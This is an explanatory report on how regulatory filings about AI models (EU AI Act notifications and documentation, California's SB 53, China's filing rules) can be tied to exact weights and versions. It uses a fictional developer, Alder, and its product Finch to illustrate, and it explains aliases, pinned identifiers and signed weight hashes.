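# Tying regulatory filings on AI models to exact weights and released versions

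## From a declaration to a running model: what has to be identified

Developers of large AI models make declarations about them to regulators or publish declarations required by law. Such a filing may state how much computation and which data the developer used to train a model, or how the model did in safety tests. The public later uses a service, in which a user sends text to a named product and a computer in a data centre sends text back. The developer can select, convert, extend or replace the model at several steps between the filing and the service, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. Tying a filing to a model means identifying the exact model or system at each step, so that someone other than the developer can tell whether the filing describes the system now running.

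This has become a practical matter in the European Union. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models under the AI Act, gained enforcement powers over their developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

A fictional developer, Alder, has a product called Finch. Alder trains a model and files its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A year later, an official at the AI Office sends Finch a question through Alder's public API, the interface for outside software, and gets an answer. Does the filed number apply to the model that produced the answer?

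The official cannot tell from the answer, because Alder's own software fills in the model name in the response. Such services can also change a lot in a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) returned in September 2026 to four commercial models that had been audited for bias in September 2025. The providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access path that the audit used. The fourth was still on offer under its old identifier but showed a significantly different pattern of bias.

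### Five links

To answer the official's question, somebody has to connect a training run, a checkpoint, the released weight files, a served configuration and a product name. Most of the difficulty arises because one item at each level can lead to several at the next.

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. A training run adjusts these numbers repeatedly so that the model's output fits the training data better. Declarations of compute and data describe the training run, but on their own they do not describe any file of weights.

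During the run the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly as insurance against crashes. A long run produces many of them. Training can also resume from a checkpoint with a different aim. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Either process starts at one checkpoint and ends at another, so the checkpoints behind a commercial product form something like a family tree, and "the model" in a filing could mean almost any of them. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that when a company keeps retraining a fine-tuned system, the accuracy level that EU law requires for a high-risk system should describe the training recipe, because a measurement on one checkpoint does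 not describe the next version.

The released weight files are the ones the developer copies to the machines that run the model for users, or publishes for download. They may not match any checkpoint byte for byte, often because of quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer bits to save memory. A model with 100 billion weights fills about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 at 4 bits. Both versions took the same compute to train, but their bytes are almost entirely different.

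The served configuration is everything that produces an answer: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider puts before the user's text), the filters, the routing between machines or models, the numerical precision and the serving software. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) treats configuration as a property of the deployment, not of the weights, and documents a model whose context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) grew from 1,048,576 tokens in preview to 1,310,720 in production. The same weights can also run in several places at once. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) give the example of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. The hosting company Together AI serves it in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while a competitor, Groq, does not disclose its precision. In the usage of *AI Identity* (2026), two deployments of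 the same weights share one identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently. That usage works well enough for a compute declaration but is poorly suited to a safety test, because the filters and the system prompt may have determined the result.

The last thing to identify is the product name, which is all that most people ever see. Providers sell several variants under one name, and their APIs accept two kinds of model name. A pinned identifier is a dated or numbered name that the provider says will keep returning the same model. An alias is a general name that the provider redirects to newer versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that OpenAI moved the alias chat-latest to a newer model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. It also shows that the alias gpt-5.6 leads to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three variants that OpenAI released together in July.

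A model name's format doesn't show whether it is an alias or a pinned identifier. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a pinned identifier. It is also hard to reconstruct later which version an alias pointed to on a given day. Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases moved to a new version "typically within a week" of its release, so there are several days on which the alias could have pointed to either version. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user asked when gpt-4o had started to point to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and received a list, compiled by another user, of aliases and their corresponding versions.

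### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, offer definitions that make the official's question exact. They start with a mapping from identifiers to configurations, which they call a resolution:

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

I is the set of identifiers, and S is the set of system configurations that matter for the kind of claim at issue. ⊥ stands for no configuration, so the mapping can also handle identifiers that don't correspond to any configuration.

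A resolution is stable for an identifier i over a context C if every observation c in C gives the same result r(i; c). The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. A claim about the system called i, meant for use in context C, is bound if the resolution is stable for i over C and r(i) is not ⊥. Any other claim is unbound. An unbound claim may still be true of the system somebody examined, but a later reader cannot reliably identify that system from the identifier.

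Suppose that Alder offers an alias, finch, and moves it from version 1 to version 2 on 15 March. The alias is stable over the first two weeks of March, provided that Alder changes nothing else, but not over the whole month. A test result for "finch" from 10 March is therefore bound for a reader who uses it on 12 March but unbound for one who wants to rely on it in April. The condition about ⊥ matters once Alder retires a model, because the retired name always returns nothing, which is stable but useless.

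Because the context can vary by place as well as date, the definition covers two problems that other writers treat separately. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, distinguishes whether an updated system is still the same system from whether two systems running at the same time count as the same. Alder's official faces the first question when she compares this year's Finch with last year's, and the second if a cloud company also sells Finch from its own data centres. Facchini divides changes over time by what happens to the identifier. In version drift, the identifier still denotes the same model, but the provider serves that model differently. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the identifier. Both kinds of drift can make a resolution unstable.

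Under the definitions, whoever makes a claim chooses S. The choice matters because a name can be stable enough for one claim in a filing but too unstable for another. For a declaration of training compute, it seems reasonable to count two configurations as the same when they run the same weights, since a new system prompt adds nothing to the operations used in training. For a claim that the model refuses certain requests, the same new prompt may change whether the claim is true.

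### Identifiers that hold by construction and identifiers that hold by promise

Software developers have dealt with this problem for decades, and their tools show what can keep an identifier stable. A version number such as 1.4.2 identifies a particular program only because a registry, a public store of software packages, keeps a record linking the package's name and number to a file. The link lasts only as long as the registry maintains that record. In 2016, a package called left-pad disappeared from the npm registry, and thousands of programs that depended on it could no longer be built.

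Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to source code, has two ways to name a state of a project: tags and commit hashes. A tag is a label that a developer attaches to a state, usually to mark a release. By convention tags stay where they are, but a developer can move or delete one, so a tag is stable only if the maintainer keeps to that commitment. Git computes a commit hash from the content of the saved state, using a hash function that turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the data gives a different value, so nobody can put other content under an existing hash. Ristea and Mavroudis call such identifiers stable by construction.

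The same computation over a model's files gives a weight hash, which changes with any change to the weights. If Alder rounds its weights from 16 bits to 4, the hash changes, although no training has taken place and the declared compute is as accurate as before. Ferrario defends a much looser standard for the AI Act, under which two systems are the same if they have the same intended function and meet the same documented requirements to the same degree, even if their parts differ. That standard may well suit a law about risk better. But applying it takes evaluation and judgement, and the parties can dispute the outcome, whereas anyone who holds the files can compare two hashes in a moment.

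A hash also identifies files, not the service that runs them. Anyone who downloads the weights can compute the hash, but someone who only sends requests to an API has to trust the company to have loaded those files. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that names each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps older versions available. They rate this as the strongest link of its kind among the sixteen providers and hosts in their sample. It is a real improvement on a name with a date in it, but a remote user still relies on Replicate to run the version she requested.

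Pinned identifiers for commercial models, like tags, depend on the provider keeping a promise. In 2023 OpenAI told customers that for a pinned model "we won't make changes that impact the outputs", according to a passage a user later quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. On the same page, it says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities, can change and occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly. "Configuration" therefore clearly doesn't cover everything that produces an answer. If Anthropic keeps its promise, the identifier is good enough for a declaration about training but not quite for one about behaviour. Whether a provider has kept its promise is harder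 to establish. None of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publishes enough for an outsider to check that the system it serves is the one described in its safety documents, and Ristea and Mavroudis conclude from OpenAI's own configuration labels that even pinned names fail their test.

### One product name, two versions

Suppose Alder pre-trains a model (its first long training, on a broad mass of text) with 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases it as Finch version 1. Alder then continues from those weights with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning and releases the result as Finch version 2, for a total of 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP (law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, 2025), so it matters whether the two amounts belong to one model,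 and to which one.

Suppose the filing gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for "Finch", with no version and no hash, and the official's question went to version 2. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a claim of this kind contains two assertions, one about the property that some system had and one about which later encounters are with that system. Alder may have honestly reported a number that is exactly right for the run that produced version 1. The official would still be mistaken if she took it as a description of the model the API serves today.

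Alder could also file the correct weight hash for version 2 next to a compute figure that is far too low. The declaration would then be false even though it referred to the right weights. A hash of the finished weights contains no information about how many operations training took, so better identifiers offer no protection against a false figure. A filing with an accurate figure still needs an identifier to show which files the figure describes.

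The two failures look much alike from outside. The official might find evidence that the model behind the API took about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is 1.6 × 10²⁴ more than the filing states. Alder may have under-reported, or it may have reported accurately on an earlier set of weights. She can't tell which, because the filing gives only the name "Finch".

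## What the rules count as one model, and which identifiers they require

Whether Alder's declaration covers version 2 of Finch depends first on what the law means by "a model". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), everything that Alder develops from one large pre-training run is the same model. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who reads "model" more narrowly takes a risk.

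### One pre-training run, one model

Under paragraph 23 of the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model. The AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. *EU Commission* (2025), a commentary on the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, points out that further work by the original provider does not create a new model, however much compute it uses. Alder could use twice as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training and would still have one model.

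The Commission defines a model broadly because development involves so many interlinked steps that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Developers quantise their models, merge the weights of several models into one set, and distil them, which means training one model on the output of another. The broad definition also closes a loophole. If Finch version 1 and the reinforcement learning that led to version 2 were separate models, Alder could point to 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one and 1.6 × 10²⁴ for the other, and neither would reach 10²⁵.

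In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the Commission has chosen a very coarse S. Every configuration that Alder derives from the run counts as the same model, so the name "Finch" refers to the same model in version 1 and version 2. That is enough to decide who owes which duties, but a reader can't use it to find out which weights somebody tested, because the legal model contains dozens of candidates.

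The definition also leaves some cases unclear. Suppose Alder trains a small model, Finch Mini, on the output of version 2. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model hard to delimit, which suggests that Mini belongs to Finch. But if Mini also had its own large pre-training run, the same paragraph seems to start a new lifecycle with that run. Merged models are harder to classify, because their weights can descend from two pre-training runs and paragraph 23 has no rule for choosing between them. The three gpt-5.6 variants that OpenAI released together could therefore be one legal model or three, depending on how OpenAI trained them.

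A model in this sense enters the market only once. The AI Act defines placing on the market as the *first* making available, so releasing version 2 of a model already on sale doesn't count. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. If Alder released version 1 in June 2025 and version 2 in 2026, then on a literal reading version 2 also gets the 2027 deadline, even if it behaves very differently. An official who wants to know which deadline applies to the version behind an API can't tell from that version's release date alone and has to know which earlier versions it came from.

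### A notification that can precede the weights

For a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The presumption of systemic risk brings further duties, including safety evaluations, incident reports and protection of the weights against theft.

The European Commission expects providers to learn early whether a model will cross the compute threshold, because large training runs need planning and developers reserve computing capacity in advance. In paragraph 31, it therefore tells them to estimate the cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle, and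 notify once the total has crossed the threshold or is going to.

A provider can thus notify the European Commission before training starts, when the model's weights are still random numbers. The finished weights may not exist for months, so the first notification can't include a hash of them. A second filing at release could supply the hash, but the guidelines don't provide for one.

Under paragraph 32, the notification should include the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations. The paragraph doesn't list a version, checkpoint or hash.

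The compute figure is also a poor substitute for an identifier. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, rounding to two significant figures leaves a band 10²⁴ FLOP wide, within which a developer can add a lot of training and still report the same number. That width is ten times the 10²³ FLOP above which the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose.

Finch is an example of a model that crosses the threshold between two versions. Alder estimates 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the pre-training run, so it doesn't have to notify the Commission before releasing version 1. Suppose it then approves a plan on 3 March for 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. (Which operations count towards the total is a separate question; here all of them do.) Alder now knows that Finch will reach 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has until 17 March to notify. It files an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If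 the training lasts until June, the notification will be about three months older than the weights of version 2.

Legally, the notification concerns Finch as a whole. Version 1 may still be available through the API with the same weights it had in February, but it belongs to the same model, and the Commission assigns systemic-risk status to models. Read literally, the rules apply the stricter duties to version 1 too, although nobody has trained it further. If Alder instead stops the reinforcement learning halfway, at 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 9.8 × 10²⁴, and Alder has reported crossing a threshold it never reached.

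This also resolves part of the official's difficulty with the API. Alder had to keep counting compute after version 1, so the fact that the filed 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP described an earlier version does not excuse Alder from the duty to notify. The official still can't use the filing to find out which version a safety test or data declaration describes.

The guidelines can also require a provider to file again after it wins an exemption. When it notifies the Commission of a model, a provider may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks despite its compute. It normally has to show, with benchmark results or forecasts of them, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters (the individual weights) and the training techniques. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again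 when a fact behind the decision is going to change substantially. For Alder, a new version with much better scores would probably count as such a change. Better filters would not help it win the exemption, because the Commission does not accept mitigations as grounds for one. Two services that run the same weights behind different filters should therefore get the same classification.

### The Model Documentation Form

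Identity gets more attention in the documentation that providers of general-purpose models have to keep. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out how a company that signs the voluntary code can meet this duty, and comes with a form that signatories may use. The *Model Documentation Form* marks each field with its intended readers: the AI Office, national authorities, and downstream providers, meaning companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The fields that help to identify a model are these:

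| Field | What the developer enters | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier, the name of the model's collection where there is one, and a list of the publicly available versions that the documentation covers | All three |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity, "where available" | AI Office and national authorities |
| Release dates | First release through any channel; first placing on the EU market | All three |
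| Model dependencies | Names and relevant versions of the models already on the market from which the developer made this one | All three |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures for the AI Office; a range for the others | All three, in different detail |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures for the AI Office; the order of magnitude for national authorities | AI Office and national authorities |

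Only the name field explicitly separates versions of the same model. Its example of a unique identifier, "Llama 3.1-405B", gives a generation and a size but no dated release. Alder could enter "Finch" and list "Finch 1, Finch 2". If it also entered its pinned identifiers and kept them fixed, a downstream company could match the documentation to the name it uses in its requests. If Alder entered an alias instead, the match would last only until Alder moved the alias.

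It is also not obvious which versions belong on the list. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes how developers test unreleased versions on public comparison sites, in private previews for selected customers, or on a random share of ordinary users. The paper finds the line between such tests and a market release unclear for general-purpose models. A developer could reasonably leave out a version that it considered only a test, even if thousands of people had received answers from it.

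The date and dependencies fields are even coarser. The two dates are the model's first release and its first release on the EU market, so Alder can fill them in correctly for version 1 and never update them. The dependencies field covers models made by modifying another model already on the market. It would help trace which models derive from which, but under paragraph 23 Finch 2 is the same model as Finch 1, so Alder can presumably write "N/A".

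Only the "model authenticity" field could hold a weight hash. The form's examples of suitable evidence are a secure hash if the developer distributes binaries (here, the model's files), or the URL endpoint if it offers the model as a service. The endpoint is the web address to which a customer's software sends requests.

A hash is much stronger evidence than an endpoint. A hash would change if the weights changed, but Alder can replace everything behind an endpoint without changing the address. Many providers also serve several models from a single address and read the model name from the request. So for closed models, which include most of the commercially important ones, the suggested evidence is weaker than a pinned identifier. An official can use it to find Finch, but not to confirm that the model she finds is the one Alder's compute figures describe.

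The words "where available" weaken the field further, since a provider with no such evidence can leave it empty. The form also has one authenticity field for a document that may cover several versions. Alder could list a hash for each version, but the wording doesn't require it. The form has no fields for the rest of the served configuration, such as the system prompt or the filters.

It is also odd that the form doesn't mark the authenticity field for downstream companies, since a company that has downloaded a model would have good reason to check its copy against the documented hash before building a product on it. The developers who could most easily provide a hash are often exempt from the whole form. A provider that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep this documentation if it meets the conditions of the exemption and its model doesn't carry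 systemic risk.

### Who holds the record, and when it changes

Alder keeps the completed form rather than filing it with an authority. Downstream companies receive their part without asking, but the AI Office receives its part only on request, and a national authority has to go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the fields that are strictly necessary.

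The European Union's code asks signatories to update the documentation when the information in it changes, including when they release new versions of the same model. Suppose Alder makes a silent update, replacing the weights behind finch but keeping the name. If Alder had put a hash in the authenticity field, that entry would now be wrong and Alder would have to correct it, whereas an endpoint would still be accurate. With an endpoint, other entries may need changing, such as the compute or the data, but an outsider would have no single value to check.

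Signatories have to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, so the official can ask what Alder had written about Finch in the month of a particular test. On the Commission's reading, the ten years start when version 1 is released. If version 1 came out in February 2026 and Alder replaces the documentation for a later version in 2035, it may delete the old text in February 2036. The code also requires signatories to answer a request with the information "in its most up-to-date form", so an official who wants older documentation has to ask for it specifically.

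When the developer keeps the archive, its reliability depends on the developer's controls. Signatories promise to protect the documents from unintended alterations and are encouraged to follow established technical standards. The measure does not require them to lodge a dated copy, or a commitment to one, with anyone else. If Alder deliberately rewrote its 2026 entry in 2028, the AI Office would need other evidence to detect the change. The form's header has a date and a document version number, but Alder fills in both.

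The EU AI Office's template for the public summary of training content requires the provider to give the versioned names of the models that the summary covers. If the provider trains a model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference. Anyone can save a dated copy of the summary because it is public. But because it describes data, two checkpoints from the same run can have identical summaries.

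Providers of models with systemic risk that follow the code's Safety and Security chapter also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the versions on the market or about to enter it, and how their risks and safeguards differ. The provider must update the report when a change undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and must do so before making any such change deliberately. This risk-based trigger suits a safety document much better than a compute threshold would. But the provider judges whether a change is material, so a small update can reach users without a new report.

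### When another company modifies the model

The rule that one pre-training run means one model applies only to the original provider. The European Commission treats another company that modifies the model as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

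Suppose a second fictional company, Birch, licenses the weights of Finch 1 and trains them further. The threshold is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the 9.0 × 10²⁴ used to train Finch 1. If Birch uses 3.5 × 10²⁴, the criterion makes it the provider of a new model. Its duties cover only its own changes, so it documents the modification and summarises the data it added. If Finch 1 already carried systemic risk, the Commission would presume that Birch's model does too, and Birch would have to notify the Commission.

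If Birch spends 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 per cent of the original, it stays below the criterion. It could do this by following Alder's recipe for version 2 exactly, and end up with similar weights and the same total of 1.06 × 10²⁵. Alder has to notify the Commission if it does this work itself. But the criterion doesn't make Birch a provider, and Birch's work isn't part of Alder's lifecycle because Birch isn't acting for Alder, so on the indicative test alone, nobody has to notify. The Commission could still find the change significant, or designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative. But it would first have to learn about the model, and the purpose of notification is to inform it of such models.

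So the legal identity of a set of weights depends partly on who trained them. This makes some sense in a law that distributes responsibility, since Alder can't assess risks that Birch creates. But the official may need facts about contracts and control to determine which filing covers a file. Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify because the customer supplies the examples, while Alder runs the training on its own machines and keeps the result. In a footnote, the Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment and says control over the weights may be an important factor, which here would point to Alder.

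Birch also has to know how much compute went into Finch. The version of the documentation form that downstream companies receive doesn't include this figure, not even as an order of magnitude, and gives only a range for the number of parameters. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

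For Finch, the threshold depends, strangely, on what a modifier knows and when it acts. Before version 2, the model is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so a modifier who doesn't know the model's training compute becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. One who knows the figure can use about ninety times as much before becoming a provider. Once Alder crosses 10²⁵ FLOP with version 2, the threshold for modifiers who don't know the figure rises a hundredfold, though the legal model is the same. Such a modifier, working from a copy of version 1, could therefore be a provider before that date but not after it, with the same files and training.

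The larger objection is that a modification can use little compute and still change a model's behavior a lot. The Commission argues that a modification's compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the compute corresponds to about a third of the data. Suppose Alder trained Finch 1 on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Birch would reach the criterion at around 5 trillion. A fine-tune on 100 million tokens is 50,000 times smaller, but it could still teach the model to answer requests that it used to refuse.

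The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third compute criterion. It calls the criterion primarily forward-looking and says it may change its approach. The Commission's questions and answers treat the one-third test almost as the rule itself, with modifiers becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are better on this point because they make a significant change in the model the actual condition and treat the compute figure as a sign of it. This leaves room to catch a dangerous fine-tune that used little compute.

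CERRE discusses changes that need no training and so would not show up in a measure of training compute. It does so mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In one example, a personnel department adjusts the scoring and the cut-off through the vendor's own settings, which shifts the risks although no code or training data has changed. Elsewhere the paper lists new tools, revised system prompts and reconfigured filters among the changes that may matter.

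High-risk systems have a different test. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment (the check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare a change with. Under the two tests, a vendor that moves its recruitment tool from Finch 1 to Finch 2 may have substantially modified the tool, while Alder has only continued the lifecycle of the same model.

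Several small modifications can also add up to a large one. Three training runs of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would take Birch to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the threshold, although each run is well below it. The Commission's section on modifications has no rule for adding them up. For high-risk systems, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. It also warns about the burden and argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, although the views are the author's own. The periodic check would be worth adopting for fine-tuned models, but it would need a record of each version, and the current rules do not secure a stable baseline.

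### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A new version can therefore need its own report in California even if the EU counts it as part of an existing model.

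The statute does not define "substantially modified". Large developers, those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, must explain in their published safety framework how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. This gives outsiders a standard to hold them to, but two developers can set different thresholds, so one may not report an update that the other would. The report must include the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and the restrictions on use. It does not have to include a version identifier or a hash. New York amended its RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, to follow the Californian law closely, so the same uncertainty about modified versions is likely to arise there.

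China's filing requirement applies to services. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of filed services with their filing numbers, and has told operators to display the model name and number in the app or on its product page. Users can look up whether an app runs on a filed model, which is more than the public can learn from the EU form. But the number identifies a named service and the company behind it, and the company can retrain the model under the same name. If the filed information changes, the filer has ten working days to report it under the rules on recommendation algorithms, to which the measures refer.

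| Rule | Unit | Identifier required | What triggers a new filing or an update | Weight hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Everything the provider develops from one large pre-training run | None listed beside the compute estimate and its method | Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP; a substantial change after an accepted exemption | No |
| EU documentation form | The same, with a list of public versions | Model name and version names | A relevant change in the documented information | Suggested if the developer distributes files, "where available" |
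| California, SB 53 | A new frontier model or a substantially modified version | No version identifier listed | Deployment of either | No |
| China, Interim Measures | A public generative AI service | Filing number, shown with the model name | A change in the filed information | Not in the measures |

Of these rules, only the EU's mention a hash, as an example in a field that the provider may leave empty. China's identifier is the easiest for users to look up, and California's version rule is the closest to ordinary speech. An official could learn something from each, but even if Alder had complied with all of them, there would still be no value to compare with the weights that Finch is running today.

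### What the AI Office has asked for since August 2026

The AI Office could ask for more than the forms require. Mondaq explains that, for general-purpose models, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documentation and any further information it needs to establish compliance. That power seems broad enough to cover a list of checkpoints, a hash for each released version, or the documentation as it stood on a given day.

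The known requests have had other subjects. One set concerned security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, five days earlier than Mondaq does. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which was online by 26 August and reported that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

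In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these published accounts mentions evidence about versions or weights, but the requests themselves are not public, so the AI Office may have asked for such evidence.

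There is also no sign that the European Commission has narrowed its definition of a model. In May 2026, the download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the text of 18 July 2025. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as the technology and the market develop.

Uuk reports on an open letter to the European Council from three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

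## Computing and filing a weight hash

If Alder had filed a weight hash for each version of Finch, an inspector could check the files on Alder's machines against those hashes. Computing a hash is easy, but two people who hash the same model get the same value only if they choose the same files, in the same format, and combine the results in the same way. A filing therefore has to include the method as well as the value.

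### From weight files to a single value

Suppose Finch 2 has 100 billion weights, which Alder stores at 16 bits each in ten 20 GB files. The same folder holds a configuration file describing the network's shape, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and perhaps training logs. Alder has to decide which of these files make up the release, and in which format. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a model hub (a website that distributes models) may offer the same weights in several formats. The bytes differ from one format to another.

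It is easy to hash the wrong files. Git LFS, an extension of Git, leaves a short text file in place of each large file until the user fetches it, so someone who hashes the folder before then hashes the placeholders instead of the weights. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to fetch the weight files with Git LFS before they check a signature.

Alder then runs each file through a hash function, usually SHA-256, which returns 256 bits. It mixes each 64-byte block of the file with the result so far, so it can't start in the middle. Signing software can save time by splitting a large file into shards of, say, 1 GB and hashing them in parallel. The hashes of the shards differ from the hash of the whole file, so the filing has to state the shard size.

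To get one value for the whole model, Alder can list every file or shard with its hash in a manifest, put the manifest into a fixed order and notation, and hash that. The alternative is a Merkle tree, which Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, use to hash models on graphics processors (GPUs). A Merkle tree joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. For four shards with hashes h₁ to h₄:

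root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. If shard 3 changes, Alder recomputes only h₃ and the two values above it. Anyone who has the root, h₄, and the combined hash of shards 1 and 2 can check shard 3 without seeing the other shards.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, already has a standard for these steps, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains the manifest and can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets as one unit, without changing the model's own files.

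Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives a good reason for signing the whole set of files together. If each file had its own signature, a user could combine files that the developer never meant to go together, such as the Finch 1 tokenizer and the Finch 2 weights, and each would still pass the check. In a demonstration with an IBM model, Red Hat deleted only the configuration file, and verification of the single signature failed although the weights were intact.

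### Signing the manifest and lodging it

A digital signature ties the manifest to a signer. Alder signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the private key leaks, whoever obtains it can sign in Alder's name for as long as people trust the key.

Sigstore, a free signing service for software, avoids long-lived keys. In the process that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, Alder's training software proves its identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and the certificate go into a public log called Rekor, and Alder stores a proof of the log entry next to the model. Anyone can still verify the signature years after the certificate expires.

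The log is append-only, which means its operator can add entries but can't change old ones without being noticed. It is itself a Merkle tree with one leaf per entry, so changing an old entry would alter the root and make it inconsistent with the roots other people had saved.

Recording the hash in a public log would fix a weakness in the EU documentation, where Alder keeps the archive and fills in the dates itself. If Alder had logged a hash in June 2026, it couldn't replace it with another in 2028 and claim the new one had been there all along. A deposit with the AI Office would also work if the Office issued a dated receipt, but a public log would also let Alder watch for signatures that somebody else had made in its name.

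However, a log accepts any number of entries, so Alder could log the hashes of twenty checkpoints and decide later which of them it had "declared". The filing itself therefore has to point to one log entry for each version.

The timing of Alder's signature also matters. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing the weights as soon as training produces them and considers it worthwhile to sign again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

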